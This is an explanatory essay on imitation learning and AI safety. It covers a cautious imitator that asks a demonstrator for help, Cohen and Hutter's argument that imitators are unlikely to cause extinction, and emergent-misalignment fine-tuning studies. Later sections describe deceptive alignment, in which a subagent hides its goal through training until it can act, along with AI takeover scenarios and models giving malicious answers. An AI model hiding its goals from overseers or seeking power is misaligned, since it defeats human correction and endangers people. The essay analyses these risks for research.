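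The problem can be much worse for robots, whose actions are continuous. An imitator can match a chess player's move exactly, but it will never match a steering angle to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves, if both the demonstrator and the imitator follow smooth, deterministic rules.

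The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator, that the recordings don't distinguish well enough. Each demonstrator's corrections keep that demonstrator's world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds, but it wouldn't be imitation. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually outperformed every trained imitator. More complex imitators, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, did better than simple ones, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. The proof covers any method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning, so inferring rewards doesn't avoid the problem.

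### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

All these results limit an average cost, and most assume a maximum cost for a step or a run. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) object that an average treats very different changes alike. Raising an event's probability from 1% to 2% adds about as much to the average as raising it from one in a billion to 1%. The second change is much more worrying, because people usually have good reasons for keeping an event that rare. They therefore wanted an imitator that keeps unlikely events unlikely, and that works in a world that never restarts, where a driver who crashes the car can't start again.

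Their imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model $\pi$ gives the probability of every action after any history of events and has a prior weight $w(\pi)$. The weights add up to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. The imitator doesn't update on its own actions.

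At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight and selects a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designer sets $\alpha$ to a small positive number, and a smaller $\alpha$ lets in more models.

For each action $a$, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The probability left over, $\theta$, is the chance that the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator:

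$$\pi^{i}(a) = \min_{\pi \in \text{top set}} \pi(a), \qquad \theta = 1 - \sum_a \pi^{i}(a)$$

Suppose there are four models of Omar, with weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The imitator drops the third model because its weight is less than a tenth of 0.96, the total weight of the first three, and it drops the fourth as well. The remaining two models give a 90% and a 60% chance that Omar would approve an application. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, so it approves with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.1. It asks Omar with the remaining probability of 0.3.

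If the true model is in the top set, the minimum for an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Including the times the demonstrator answers, the total probability of an action is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would have been if the demonstrator always answered. For example, if the first model of Omar is right, he refuses 10% of such applications, and he and the machine together refuse 13%. An action that the demonstrator would never take still has a probability of zero.

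### What Cohen and colleagues proved

Write $w$ for the prior weight of the true demonstrator model, $|A|$ for the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ for the chance of asking at step $t$. The results share a constant:

$$s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

The theorem on limited querying is that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over an infinite future, is at most $s$:

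$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right] \le s$$

The imitator therefore asks less and less often, but it need not stop. If the chance of asking at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes of these chances would add up to only about 2.6, but the demonstrator could still expect about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and more after that.

Another theorem shows that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. The other guarantees depend on it staying there. A designer who knew $w$ could set $\alpha = w/1000$, so that the chance of ever losing the true model is at most 0.1%.

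The main theorem, on preserving unlikeliness, takes any bad event $B$ that would have probability $p$ over $t$ steps if the demonstrator did everything. With the imitator running, the probability that $B$ happens while the true model stays in the top set is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}$$

This bound goes to zero as $p$ does, but very slowly, because $p$ appears only inside logarithms. The factors of $1+\theta$ multiply over many steps, and the query theorem limits them only on average. An unlikely event might be one in which the imitator keeps asking for much longer than usual. The full risk also includes the chance, at most $\alpha/w$, that the true model drops out of the top set.

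### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a made-up travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, an employee decides whether it should have each of four features, such as plenty of vegetarian dishes or a Michelin star. The employee asks for each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Three clients with four features each make 12 probabilities, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client leaves once the recommendations are more than 100 times likelier under some other set of probabilities than under the correct set, so a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves the first time it is missing.

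After 1,000 steps of one run, the imitator was still cautious. The employee's true probability of making one recommendation to the second client was 0.22. Models in the top set assigned this recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest. It did the same for all 16 possible recommendations, which left a chance of about 63% that it would ask the employee.

Over a full run of 32,768 steps, the imitator needed far less help, asking an average of 487 questions per run across 20 runs. A client wants a restaurant in three out of eight steps, so the employee would otherwise have faced about 12,288 decisions per run. The imitator asked the employee about 4% of them. No client left in any run, which is encouraging, but 20 runs are few for measuring a rare event. Even if the true chance of losing a client were 14% per run, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing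 no losses in 20 runs.

The theorem on limited querying is almost no help in predicting this performance. Cohen and colleagues used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, and there are 17 possible actions, counting doing nothing. If every model starts with the same weight, then

$$s = 17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2 \times 10^{50}$$

The sum of the cubes can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, even if the imitator asks at every step. The theorem also implies a limit of $t^{2/3}s^{1/3}$ on the expected number of questions in $t$ steps, but this is lower than $t$ only when $t$ exceeds $s$, which is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. A computer running at a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken about $4 \times 10^{26}$ steps. Raising $\alpha$ to $w/100$, which allows up to a 1% chance of losing the true model, lowers $s$ to about $3 \times 10^{31}$, which is still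 more steps than that computer would have taken.

The bound on bad events is just as loose. For a full run of the toy test, it drops below 1 only if the employee's own probability of causing the event is less than about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$, a decimal with roughly 27 billion billion zeros after the point.

The guarantee is strong, however, for actions the employee would never take. The probability of these actions stays at zero as long as the true model is in the top set, and here the chance that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$, or about 5 in a billion. The client who always wants a Michelin star has this protection. It would be harder to give Omar's employer the same assurance, because standard neural networks assign every action at least a tiny probability, so a list of them can't include a model of someone who would never approve a certain loan.

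### Why the bounds are so loose, and whether they could be better

The number of questions grows quickly as $w$, the prior weight of the true model, shrinks. Because $\alpha$ has to be below $w$, the constant $s$ grows at least as fast as $1/w^4$, and $w$ would be tiny for a realistic list of models.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post announcing the result, Christiano argued that part of this is unavoidable. Suppose there are a thousand wrong models, and each disagrees with the demonstrator on only one decision, a different one for each model. A question about one decision then eliminates only one wrong model, so the imitator may need about a thousand questions. The number of questions would have to grow at least in proportion to $1/w$.

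Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it unrealistic because most wrong models disagree with the true one early and often, so each early question should eliminate a large share of them. Christiano replied that a theorem that relies on this must state it as an assumption. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when demonstrators don't act at random. If dangerous models have a combined prior weight of at most $m$, the imitator can act by itself whenever one answer leads the other by more than $m$ in total weight. The number of questions is then roughly $\ln(1/m) + m/w$, so a tiny $w$ doesn't make it large as long as $m$ is tiny too. Christiano accepted this but thought that $m/w$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

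Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied learners that can ask a mentor for help in settings where mistakes are irreversible. They proved that in general such a learner either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable in an ordinary setting without catastrophes.

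Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to earning high reward as well as avoiding disaster. Their learner asks the mentor for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. The method assumes that what is right in one situation is usually right in similar ones. The learner's average shortfall per step compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero. But the bound on the total shortfall grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, this growth term exceeds 500,000 before constants are included, and most real situations have more than ten dimensions.

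### The assumptions

Cohen and colleagues prove their theorems on the assumption that the list of models includes the true demonstrator, and they concede that this is often infeasible. The imitator asks only when its top models disagree, but the models can agree on the wrong action. If every model of Omar takes only the paperwork into account, they will all predict that he approves the loan to the director's brother, and the imitator won't ask. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator would be about as safe as the best model on the list, but they haven't proved it.

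The designer also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. If $\alpha$ is higher than $w$, the true model is no longer guaranteed to stay in the top set. If $\alpha$ is much too low, the imitator may query the demonstrator about nearly every decision. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but have no general method for estimating $w$. Training the imitator on a long series of the demonstrator's decisions first would help, since the true model's weight should rise as the evidence rules out other models.

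The imitator is difficult to implement in practice because it has to compare many models at every step. Ordinary training of a neural network produces only one, so there is no disagreement to measure. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) nevertheless uses this imitator as a theoretical starting point for safer optimisation.

The main theorem also assumes that the world reacts the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the action, a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness. This may not hold at a bank. Once fraudsters know that a machine makes most of the decisions, they can send it thousands of applications to find out which ones it approves, which they would never have tried with Omar. The demonstrator's behavior must not change either, but someone who used to decide 12,288 cases and now sees only the 487 hardest may get out of practice or start to approve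 whatever the machine passes on. The theory also assumes that the demonstrator answers before anything else happens, which is reasonable for restaurant recommendations but not for a car about to leave the road.

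## Could a good imitator still become dangerous?

A bank could check every decision Omar's imitator made for a year, find nothing wrong, and still not know what it would do the next year. The formal bounds for the cautious imitator don't cover the single large neural network that a bank would probably train. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue informally that even such a network would be very unlikely to cause human extinction.

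The argument has three premises. First, no human has ever gained total control over humanity, in the sense of leaving everyone else defenceless. Second, a human who did would very probably not cause or accept human extinction. Third, a highly advanced imitator will behave much like a human, because its training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from one. Taking control and letting everyone die would both be very unlike a human, so an advanced imitator would very likely do neither.

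Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible. They think a sufficiently competent planner could plausibly cause extinction, and they want regulators to restrict such planners without putting the same burden on imitators. A system that maximises an inferred reward over many years would be one of these planners.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is narrow, since an accurate copy of a fraudster will still commit fraud. The argument's two protections, that an imitator is unlikely to take over the world and that it would be reluctant to kill everyone if it did, are also less independent than they seem. If an imitator were different enough from people to take over the world, we would have little reason to expect it to share their reluctance to kill. Its safety therefore depends almost entirely on how closely it resembles people, and all six objections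 that Cohen and Hutter answer concern, in some way, whether that resemblance would hold.

### Goal-seeking parts

To imitate someone, a system has to predict what they would do, and good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to attend to and what to think about next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2008 that some part of the system would have to make these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. More resources help with almost any goal, so this part might try to take over the world in order to predict better. The imitator could then do harm while it was still computing its prediction, even if every action it went on to choose was one the person would have taken.

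Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would have no reason to think it could affect the world. In all its experience, its choices have changed only a computation that ends when the prediction comes out. It can explain everything it has seen without assuming that its choices affect the outside world, and that explanation is simpler than one that includes the assumption.

They also consider the objection that an imitator has to understand Earth to predict people, and Earth contains the computer it runs on, so perhaps the more complicated model requires nothing extra. But the part that chooses between actions has to know what would happen if it did things that it doesn't in fact do. A description of what actually happens on Earth doesn't include that, so the part would have to add it without evidence.

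This argument is fairly convincing for a predictor that computes one answer and stops. It is weaker for a system that searches the web or runs programs while working on a prediction, because its choices have visible effects on other computers before it finishes.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself be able to reason that way, and that the part doing the reasoning might discover that controlling people is the best means to its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and produces only a plan. If the imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account, working out the plan doesn't send the emails. They add that imitating people doesn't require planning that uses every available resource,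 since people plan rather lazily. Their reply leaves open whether a planning part could get its own goal and a way to act on it by some other route.

### Hypothetical beings and fictional machines

A 2016 essay by Christiano raises an unusual objection. A predictor considers many explanations of where its data come from. One is that intelligent beings in another universe are broadcasting the data, hoping that someone is using a predictor to explain exactly those data. The beings would match human behaviour for a long time, then insert a well-timed "mistake" that served their own interests. An imitator that gave this explanation enough weight would resemble a human until that critical moment, then reproduce the mistake. Christiano considers this possible for advanced AI systems, but not likely.

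The dispute is about which explanation is simpler. In the standard theory of prediction, each extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves its prior weight. Christiano's beings pick a world at random from those worth influencing, and happen to pick ours. Cohen and Hutter point out that another explanation could leave out the beings and have the data come directly from a randomly chosen world of that kind. Both explanations have to specify Earth and the place on Earth where the data originate, but Christiano's also has to describe the beings and their scheme. If that took 20 more bits, his explanation would start with about a millionth of the other's weight. More data wouldn't change the ratio, because the two explanations make the same predictions until the mistake.

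Cohen and Hutter don't calculate the actual difference in length. They report that Christiano seemed to accept their point that the beings also have to find the right location, but that later conversations left this unclear. Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator has some protection either way. As long as the true model was still in its top set, it would probably ask the demonstrator when the two explanations disagreed.

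The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a different failure in a 2022 short story. A system that imitates human text treats its own recent actions as the opening of a story about an AI taking over the world, and continues the story. Such a system might imitate a human author perfectly and still be dangerous, because the author it imitates is writing a villain.

Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has little reason to adopt this belief unless someone deliberately prompts it with such a story. Even then, human authors don't know how to take over the world. A fictional AI's plan succeeds because the author says it does, and connecting the author's keyboard to the internet wouldn't make it work.

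There is some support for a weaker version of Branwen's worry, in which the character a model imitates can't conquer the world but can still do things like lie to a customer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared language models whose initial training data differed in its coverage of AI. The models that misbehaved least were either trained on extra material about well-behaved AI or had discussion of AI filtered out of their data.

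### Planning without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, machine learning researcher David Krueger (2019) raises a more ordinary problem. Human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to the person's planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. The resulting planner might be slightly wrong, and gaining power could be useful to a planner without the right limits.

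Krueger's example is a limit on how far ahead someone looks. Suppose a manager ignores everything more than six months away, and the imitator learns how she plans but misses this limit. A scheme for gaining influence loses 10 units of value now and gains 1 unit a month. To the manager it is worth $6 - 10 = -4$, so she doesn't pursue it. For a planner with no limit, it breaks even after ten months and gains 1 unit every month after that. The two planners make the same choices on projects that end within six months, so recordings of those projects would look the same for both, and the planner without the limit may be simpler to describe.

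Cohen and Hutter answer a broader version of the argument, in which optimal behaviour is simpler to describe than human behaviour. They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its training data. A model in which people usually act in human ways, but optimally in a few special contexts, is more complicated than one in which they always act in human ways. A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid this added complexity, but people can't generally recognise optimal actions, so it is unclear how anyone would assemble one.

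They also think the argument confuses two kinds of competence. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is being very careful, but doesn't first seize the world's resources to make sure the paper turns out well. The recordings contain many examples of careful work and none of people taking over the world, so an imitator could easily tell the two apart.

Krueger and Cohen had already argued about this in 2019, in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post in which Cohen proposed making AI safer by having it imitate households of people. Cohen imagined a predictor that weights hypotheses by how well they predict what people do. The hypothesis that the demonstrator is a superhuman planner pursuing some goal would lose its weight almost immediately, because the demonstrator doesn't take over the world. If this hypothesis made each recorded action a tenth as likely as the hypothesis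 of a human-like planner did, 20 actions would cut its weight relative to that hypothesis by a factor of $10^{20}$.

Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was. He was picturing an ordinary deep neural network, which often seems to learn through sudden general insights and refine them later. Such a network might learn to plan before it learns the limits on human planning, and be dangerous in the meantime.

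The danger during that period depends on whether the network can act. When engineers train only on recordings, they can wait until training ends before connecting the network to anything. Cohen was optimistic about weeding out unwanted planners, but only if people see nothing except the finished network. DAgger and similar methods don't meet this condition, because they let half-trained imitators act.

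Training can also correct the planner only where the recordings show the person's limits. A full record of the manager's life would include holidays and missed opportunities that a planner with no limits would never allow, but a record of only her six-month projects might include neither. Krueger's objection is therefore stronger against an imitator trained on one narrow job than against one trained on a wide range of a person's behaviour.

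The evidence from existing imitators is mixed. Chess models trained on one player reproduce many of that player's blunders instead of correcting them, which supports Cohen's view. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested were more rational than the people they copied, which is the kind of error Krueger expects. But answering a survey too rationally is very different from seizing power. Krueger also allows that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless, and suggests that designers could rule out planners by restricting the kinds of model they train.

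### Behaving well until training ends

A planner with the wrong goal might survive training by hiding that goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this deceptive alignment. Suppose two imitator networks fit the recordings equally well. One simulates what a person would do and outputs that. The other contains a part with its own goal, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent. The subagent understands that it is in training and that training will alter it if the network predicts badly. So it lets the network imitate people well, keeps its goal intact, and waits until it can act on the outside world. Both networks would score well in training, so engineers couldn't tell from the score which one they had.

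This directly challenges the assumption that the imitator resembles the person, since a close match during training might reveal nothing about later behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that it could happen. Cohen and Hutter add that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, where engineers train a system to earn reward, and that they themselves adapted the argument to imitators. They say that Hubinger and many others believe the danger applies to any kind of machine learning.

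Their first reply is that the subagent would have to think of itself as something that persists from one training step to the next and will later control a deployed system. Yet training selects it only for helping with the current prediction, so it gains nothing from caring about anything after that. It also couldn't work out from the data whether it should regard the network as "itself" after a change to the network's parameters. An agent can choose actions well without any such view of its identity.

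The reply is weaker for networks trained on large amounts of text. That text includes many descriptions of how engineers train and deploy AI systems, so such a network has much of the knowledge the subagent needs. Cohen and Hutter are right that this knowledge doesn't give a network a goal or a reason to apply the knowledge to itself. But it does leave the network closer to the required beliefs than one trained only on Omar's loan files.

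Cohen and Hutter's other reply is that training would gradually remove the subagent. Any network that imitates people well must contain a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful contribution is to approve that prediction every time. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler, or put its parameters to better use, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent can't prevent this by choosing its outputs cleverly, because approving is its only acceptable choice.

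This reply has a gap when the imitation is nearly perfect. Suppose the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $q(a)$ in some situation and the imitator gives it probability $p(a)$. Under the logarithmic loss, the average gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is

$$-\sum_a q(a)\,\nabla \ln p(a) = -\sum_a \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\,\nabla p(a)$$

If $p = q$, the right side becomes $-\nabla\sum_a p(a)$. Probabilities add up to 1, so this gradient is zero for every parameter in the network, including the subagent's. Ana's doughnut days push the parameters one way and her salad days push them back, and over time the changes cancel. Individual updates still change the subagent's parameters, and a penalty on large parameters would still gradually shrink them, but the recordings no longer steadily weaken the subagent.

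Real imitators are never perfect, so training still puts some pressure on them to change. Abilities that a network doesn't use tend to decay. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a network that learns to identify both pictures and musicians. If engineers stop training it on music, it will gradually get worse at recognising musicians. An unused tendency to betray people might fade in the same way.

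Cohen had raised a similar idea in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*. He suggested that the subagent in effect chooses at every step between blending in and turning on people, and that training would keep pushing it towards blending in. Another commenter objected that a subagent that has worked out what its trainers want will imitate well whatever its own goal is. Its goal then doesn't affect its predictions, so training would improve the predictions without changing the goal. Cohen conceded that this was possible for a very careful subagent, but thought it would struggle to keep any inclination to turn on people.

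Cohen and Hutter say this part of their case is not a "knockdown argument" because it depends on the network's architecture. If a network uses the same parameters for several purposes, or runs the same layers repeatedly, the subagent may overlap with the part that imitates people. They think training would still tend to specialise the shared parameters for imitation, but they put much more trust in arguments that don't depend on how future systems are built. Their reply makes deceptive alignment look unlikely in a pure imitator but doesn't rule it out.

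### When the person isn't safe either

All these replies assume that resembling a person is safe. In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter objected that no human has ever controlled humanity because of a lack of ability rather than a choice to refrain. The history of failed conquests is therefore weak evidence of what a person, or a copy of one, would do with far greater abilities. The commenter thought imitators are probably safe because they won't be very powerful, but warned against relying on that weakness in the long run.

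Another commenter replied that most people want extra wealth less as they get richer, so someone who has just received $10 million can look after their family without taking big risks to reach $10 trillion. The critic guessed that at least 10% of people would take the $10 trillion without others' broad consent if they could keep and spend it. Neither had any data on this. Both thought it likely that few people would choose to cause human extinction even if they could, so Cohen and Hutter's conclusion may survive the objection, though an imitator that avoided extinction could still become a tyrant.

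If the guess of 10% were right, it would matter a great deal whom the system copied. A system that drew a new person from the population for each of 50 powerful positions would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one who would abuse the position. A system that always copied one randomly chosen person would have a 10% chance of abusing all 50. Its designers could improve those odds by choosing the person carefully, but the best evidence would be how someone had behaved with great power, which few people have had. Omar's record of standing up to a director doesn't show how he would act as the director.

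An imitator may also face situations that no person has been in. It might operate much faster than a human, or notice evidence that it isn't human. Some commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that it would then panic or turn hostile, as a person might. Cohen suggested asking what the real demonstrators would do if they saw the same things. If they were well-adjusted people, he didn't expect everyone to end up dead, however strange the situation became. His view about extinction is plausible, but well-adjusted people make serious mistakes when they are frightened or isolated, and an accurate copy would make them too.

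Reward inference could in principle do better here. A system that learned that Omar values honesty might stay honest under pressure that would make Omar himself give in. But it would have to recognise that his lapses don't reflect his values, and his behaviour alone may not show this.

### When narrow training changes everything else

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence about resemblance. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on a small dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset contained 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that had security holes. This was supervised training on examples, the same basic method that produces an imitator. Betley and colleagues then asked the model unrelated questions, such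 as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers were malicious, and it sometimes said that it wanted to harm people. The researchers called this effect "emergent misalignment".

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original experiment found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions that the researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. Fine-tuning on nearly the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the requests presented it as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code must have made the difference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this second control as defining the phenomenon.

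Later work found the effect in other areas, though not in every model. Wang and colleagues produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed the effect in one of two training runs.

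Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than bad code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found this in all four open models they tested, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. They also tested whether human writing could cause misalignment. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the internal features linked to misalignment, and many of these were about villains and domination. They then fine-tuned three of the models on a selection of these documents, lightly cleaned up and paired with matching requests. For comparison, they trained two of the models on new questions and answers that an AI wrote based on the same documents.

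| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly harmful AI-written advice | 17–35% | 4–18% |
| Good AI-written advice | 0–0.4% | 1–8% |
| Human-written documents on dark themes | 0.4–5% | 4–83% |
| AI-written answers based on such documents | 1–11% | 2–16% |

Vetter and colleagues' ranges cover different models and training settings. An AI judge graded the answers, and the misaligned share includes only reasonably coherent ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that such rates are sensitive to the questions, the judge and the cut-offs. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

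Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a language model has learned to represent many kinds of character, and that bad examples make it act like a bad one. In support, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of character-related directions in a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that a model gave more malicious answers to questions it represented as closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. The apparent quick recovery of models retrained on good examples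 also mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length.

### What this means for a copy of one decent person

A decent person doesn't secretly put security holes in other people's software, and training on correct examples hasn't caused the effect. Good examples may even have the opposite effect. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved answers in some safety categories made a model safer in categories left out of the training. A bank that trains a model on Omar's honest work should therefore expect any change in the model's behavior on unrelated subjects to be an improvement.

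But decent people make mistakes, and without evidence of their intent, a model may be unable to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. When they mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Most professionals make mistakes less often than that, but Wang and colleagues caution that smaller shares of bad examples can also affect a model.

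Missing context may be a bigger problem than mistakes. In the security-course experiment, nearly identical code did not have its bad effect when the request included an explanation. Real recordings often leave the explanation out. If Omar refuses a loan because of a confidential police warning, the file may show only that he turned down a qualified customer without giving a reason. Enough files like this could teach the imitator to behave like a harsher or less honest person than Omar. Krueger also listed missing context among the reasons an imitator might end up making decisions very differently.

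Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human data has reliably caused emergent misalignment, which is somewhat reassuring. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on human-written data only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. However, web documents aren't recordings of one person doing a job. Training on them often made the models in Vetter and colleagues' tests incoherent, so it is hard to tell what better-suited human examples would do.

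The experiments show that a model can learn its task well and still behave worse on other subjects, so the bank should also test the imitator on subjects other than loans. In the models that Schreiber and Goldstein studied, misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the task. Stopping training before it appeared kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Losing the rest is acceptable for most purposes, but the bank chose Omar for his rare refusals, which may be among the last things an imitator learns.

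## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about goals

The bank can train and test a copy of Omar without working out why he refuses certain loans. A system that infers his goals has to work out why, and even unlimited records of his behaviour may not be enough. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, or at least narrow the possibilities to a class of reward functions that are equivalent in practice. How much is identifiable depends on what the designer already knows about how a person's behaviour relates to what they want.

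### A correct rationality model still leaves a gap

Ana's reward function is still not identifiable even if she is Boltzmann rational, the designer knows her beta and how much she discounts the future, and the recordings are long enough to give the exact probability of everything she does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state doesn't change what she does, because only the differences between the values affect her choices.

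The designer can add a different amount in every state. Write $\Phi(s)$ for the amount in state $s$, which researchers call a potential. Kang proves that the reward function

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

produces exactly the same behaviour as $r$. The value of each next state rises by $\Phi(s')$, and the last term cancels that rise, so the value of every action in state $s$ goes up by $\Phi(s)$. Every exponential in the Boltzmann formula then grows by the same factor, which also cancels. The converse holds too. Reward functions that don't differ in this way produce different behaviour, so the potential is the only thing left undetermined.

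Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, put the result in a form that makes it easy to see how much is missing. In the maximum-entropy version of the model, a designer can write down any value $V(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the observed policy:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

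With 10 states and 3 actions in each, the reward function has 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 10 are the values the designer was free to choose.

In practice, this means that behaviour doesn't show whether a person wants something for itself or for what it leads to. Suppose doughnuts make Ana drowsy in the afternoon, salads leave her alert, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Her purchases show that the doughnut's total value is 0.85 higher than the salad's, but the total can divide between lunch and the afternoon in any proportion:

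| Value of a drowsy afternoon, compared with an alert one | Immediate reward of the doughnut, compared with the salad | Days she would buy a doughnut that didn't make her drowsy |
|---|---|---|
| The same | +0.85 | 70% |
| 1 unit lower | +1.75 | 85% |
| 1 unit higher | −0.05 | 49% |

As long as doughnuts make Ana drowsy, a maximiser would buy the doughnut whichever row is right. But if a bakery starts to sell doughnuts that leave her alert, a maximiser that had settled on the last row would switch her to salad. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume the demonstrator doesn't look ahead, which here means choosing the top row.

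Watching Ana buy the new doughnuts would resolve the ambiguity about her goals. Cao and colleagues prove that a designer can identify the reward function up to a constant by observing a person with the same wants in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. The constant doesn't matter because adding it to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The environments must differ in a relevant way, which *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls being "value-distinguishing". Changing only the bakery's wallpaper, for example, would not help the designer infer what Ana wants.

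Economists usually fill the gap instead by assuming that the reward of one action is known in every state. Kang shows that the rest of the reward function can then be inferred from behaviour. In the study of Harold Zurcher's buses, this action was replacing an engine. Rawat and Rust point out that the model can fit the behaviour perfectly even when the assumption is wrong, so the data may not reveal the error. Kang considers the assumption a mere normalisation, because it doesn't limit which choices the model can represent. For Ana, however, the designer would have to decide in advance how rewarding some activity is when she is drowsy and when she is alert, which is most of what the designer wanted to find out.

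Ana prefers doughnuts but sometimes buys salad. The designer knows exactly how such choices arise, so can infer from how often she buys salad how much more she likes doughnuts. If she always made the best choice, her purchases would show only that she prefers doughnuts.

### When nobody knows the planner

In real life, the designer doesn't know exactly how Ana's inconsistency arises. Christiano isolates this difficulty in the "easy goal inference problem", where the designer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. It is easy only compared with the real one, in which data and computing power are limited.

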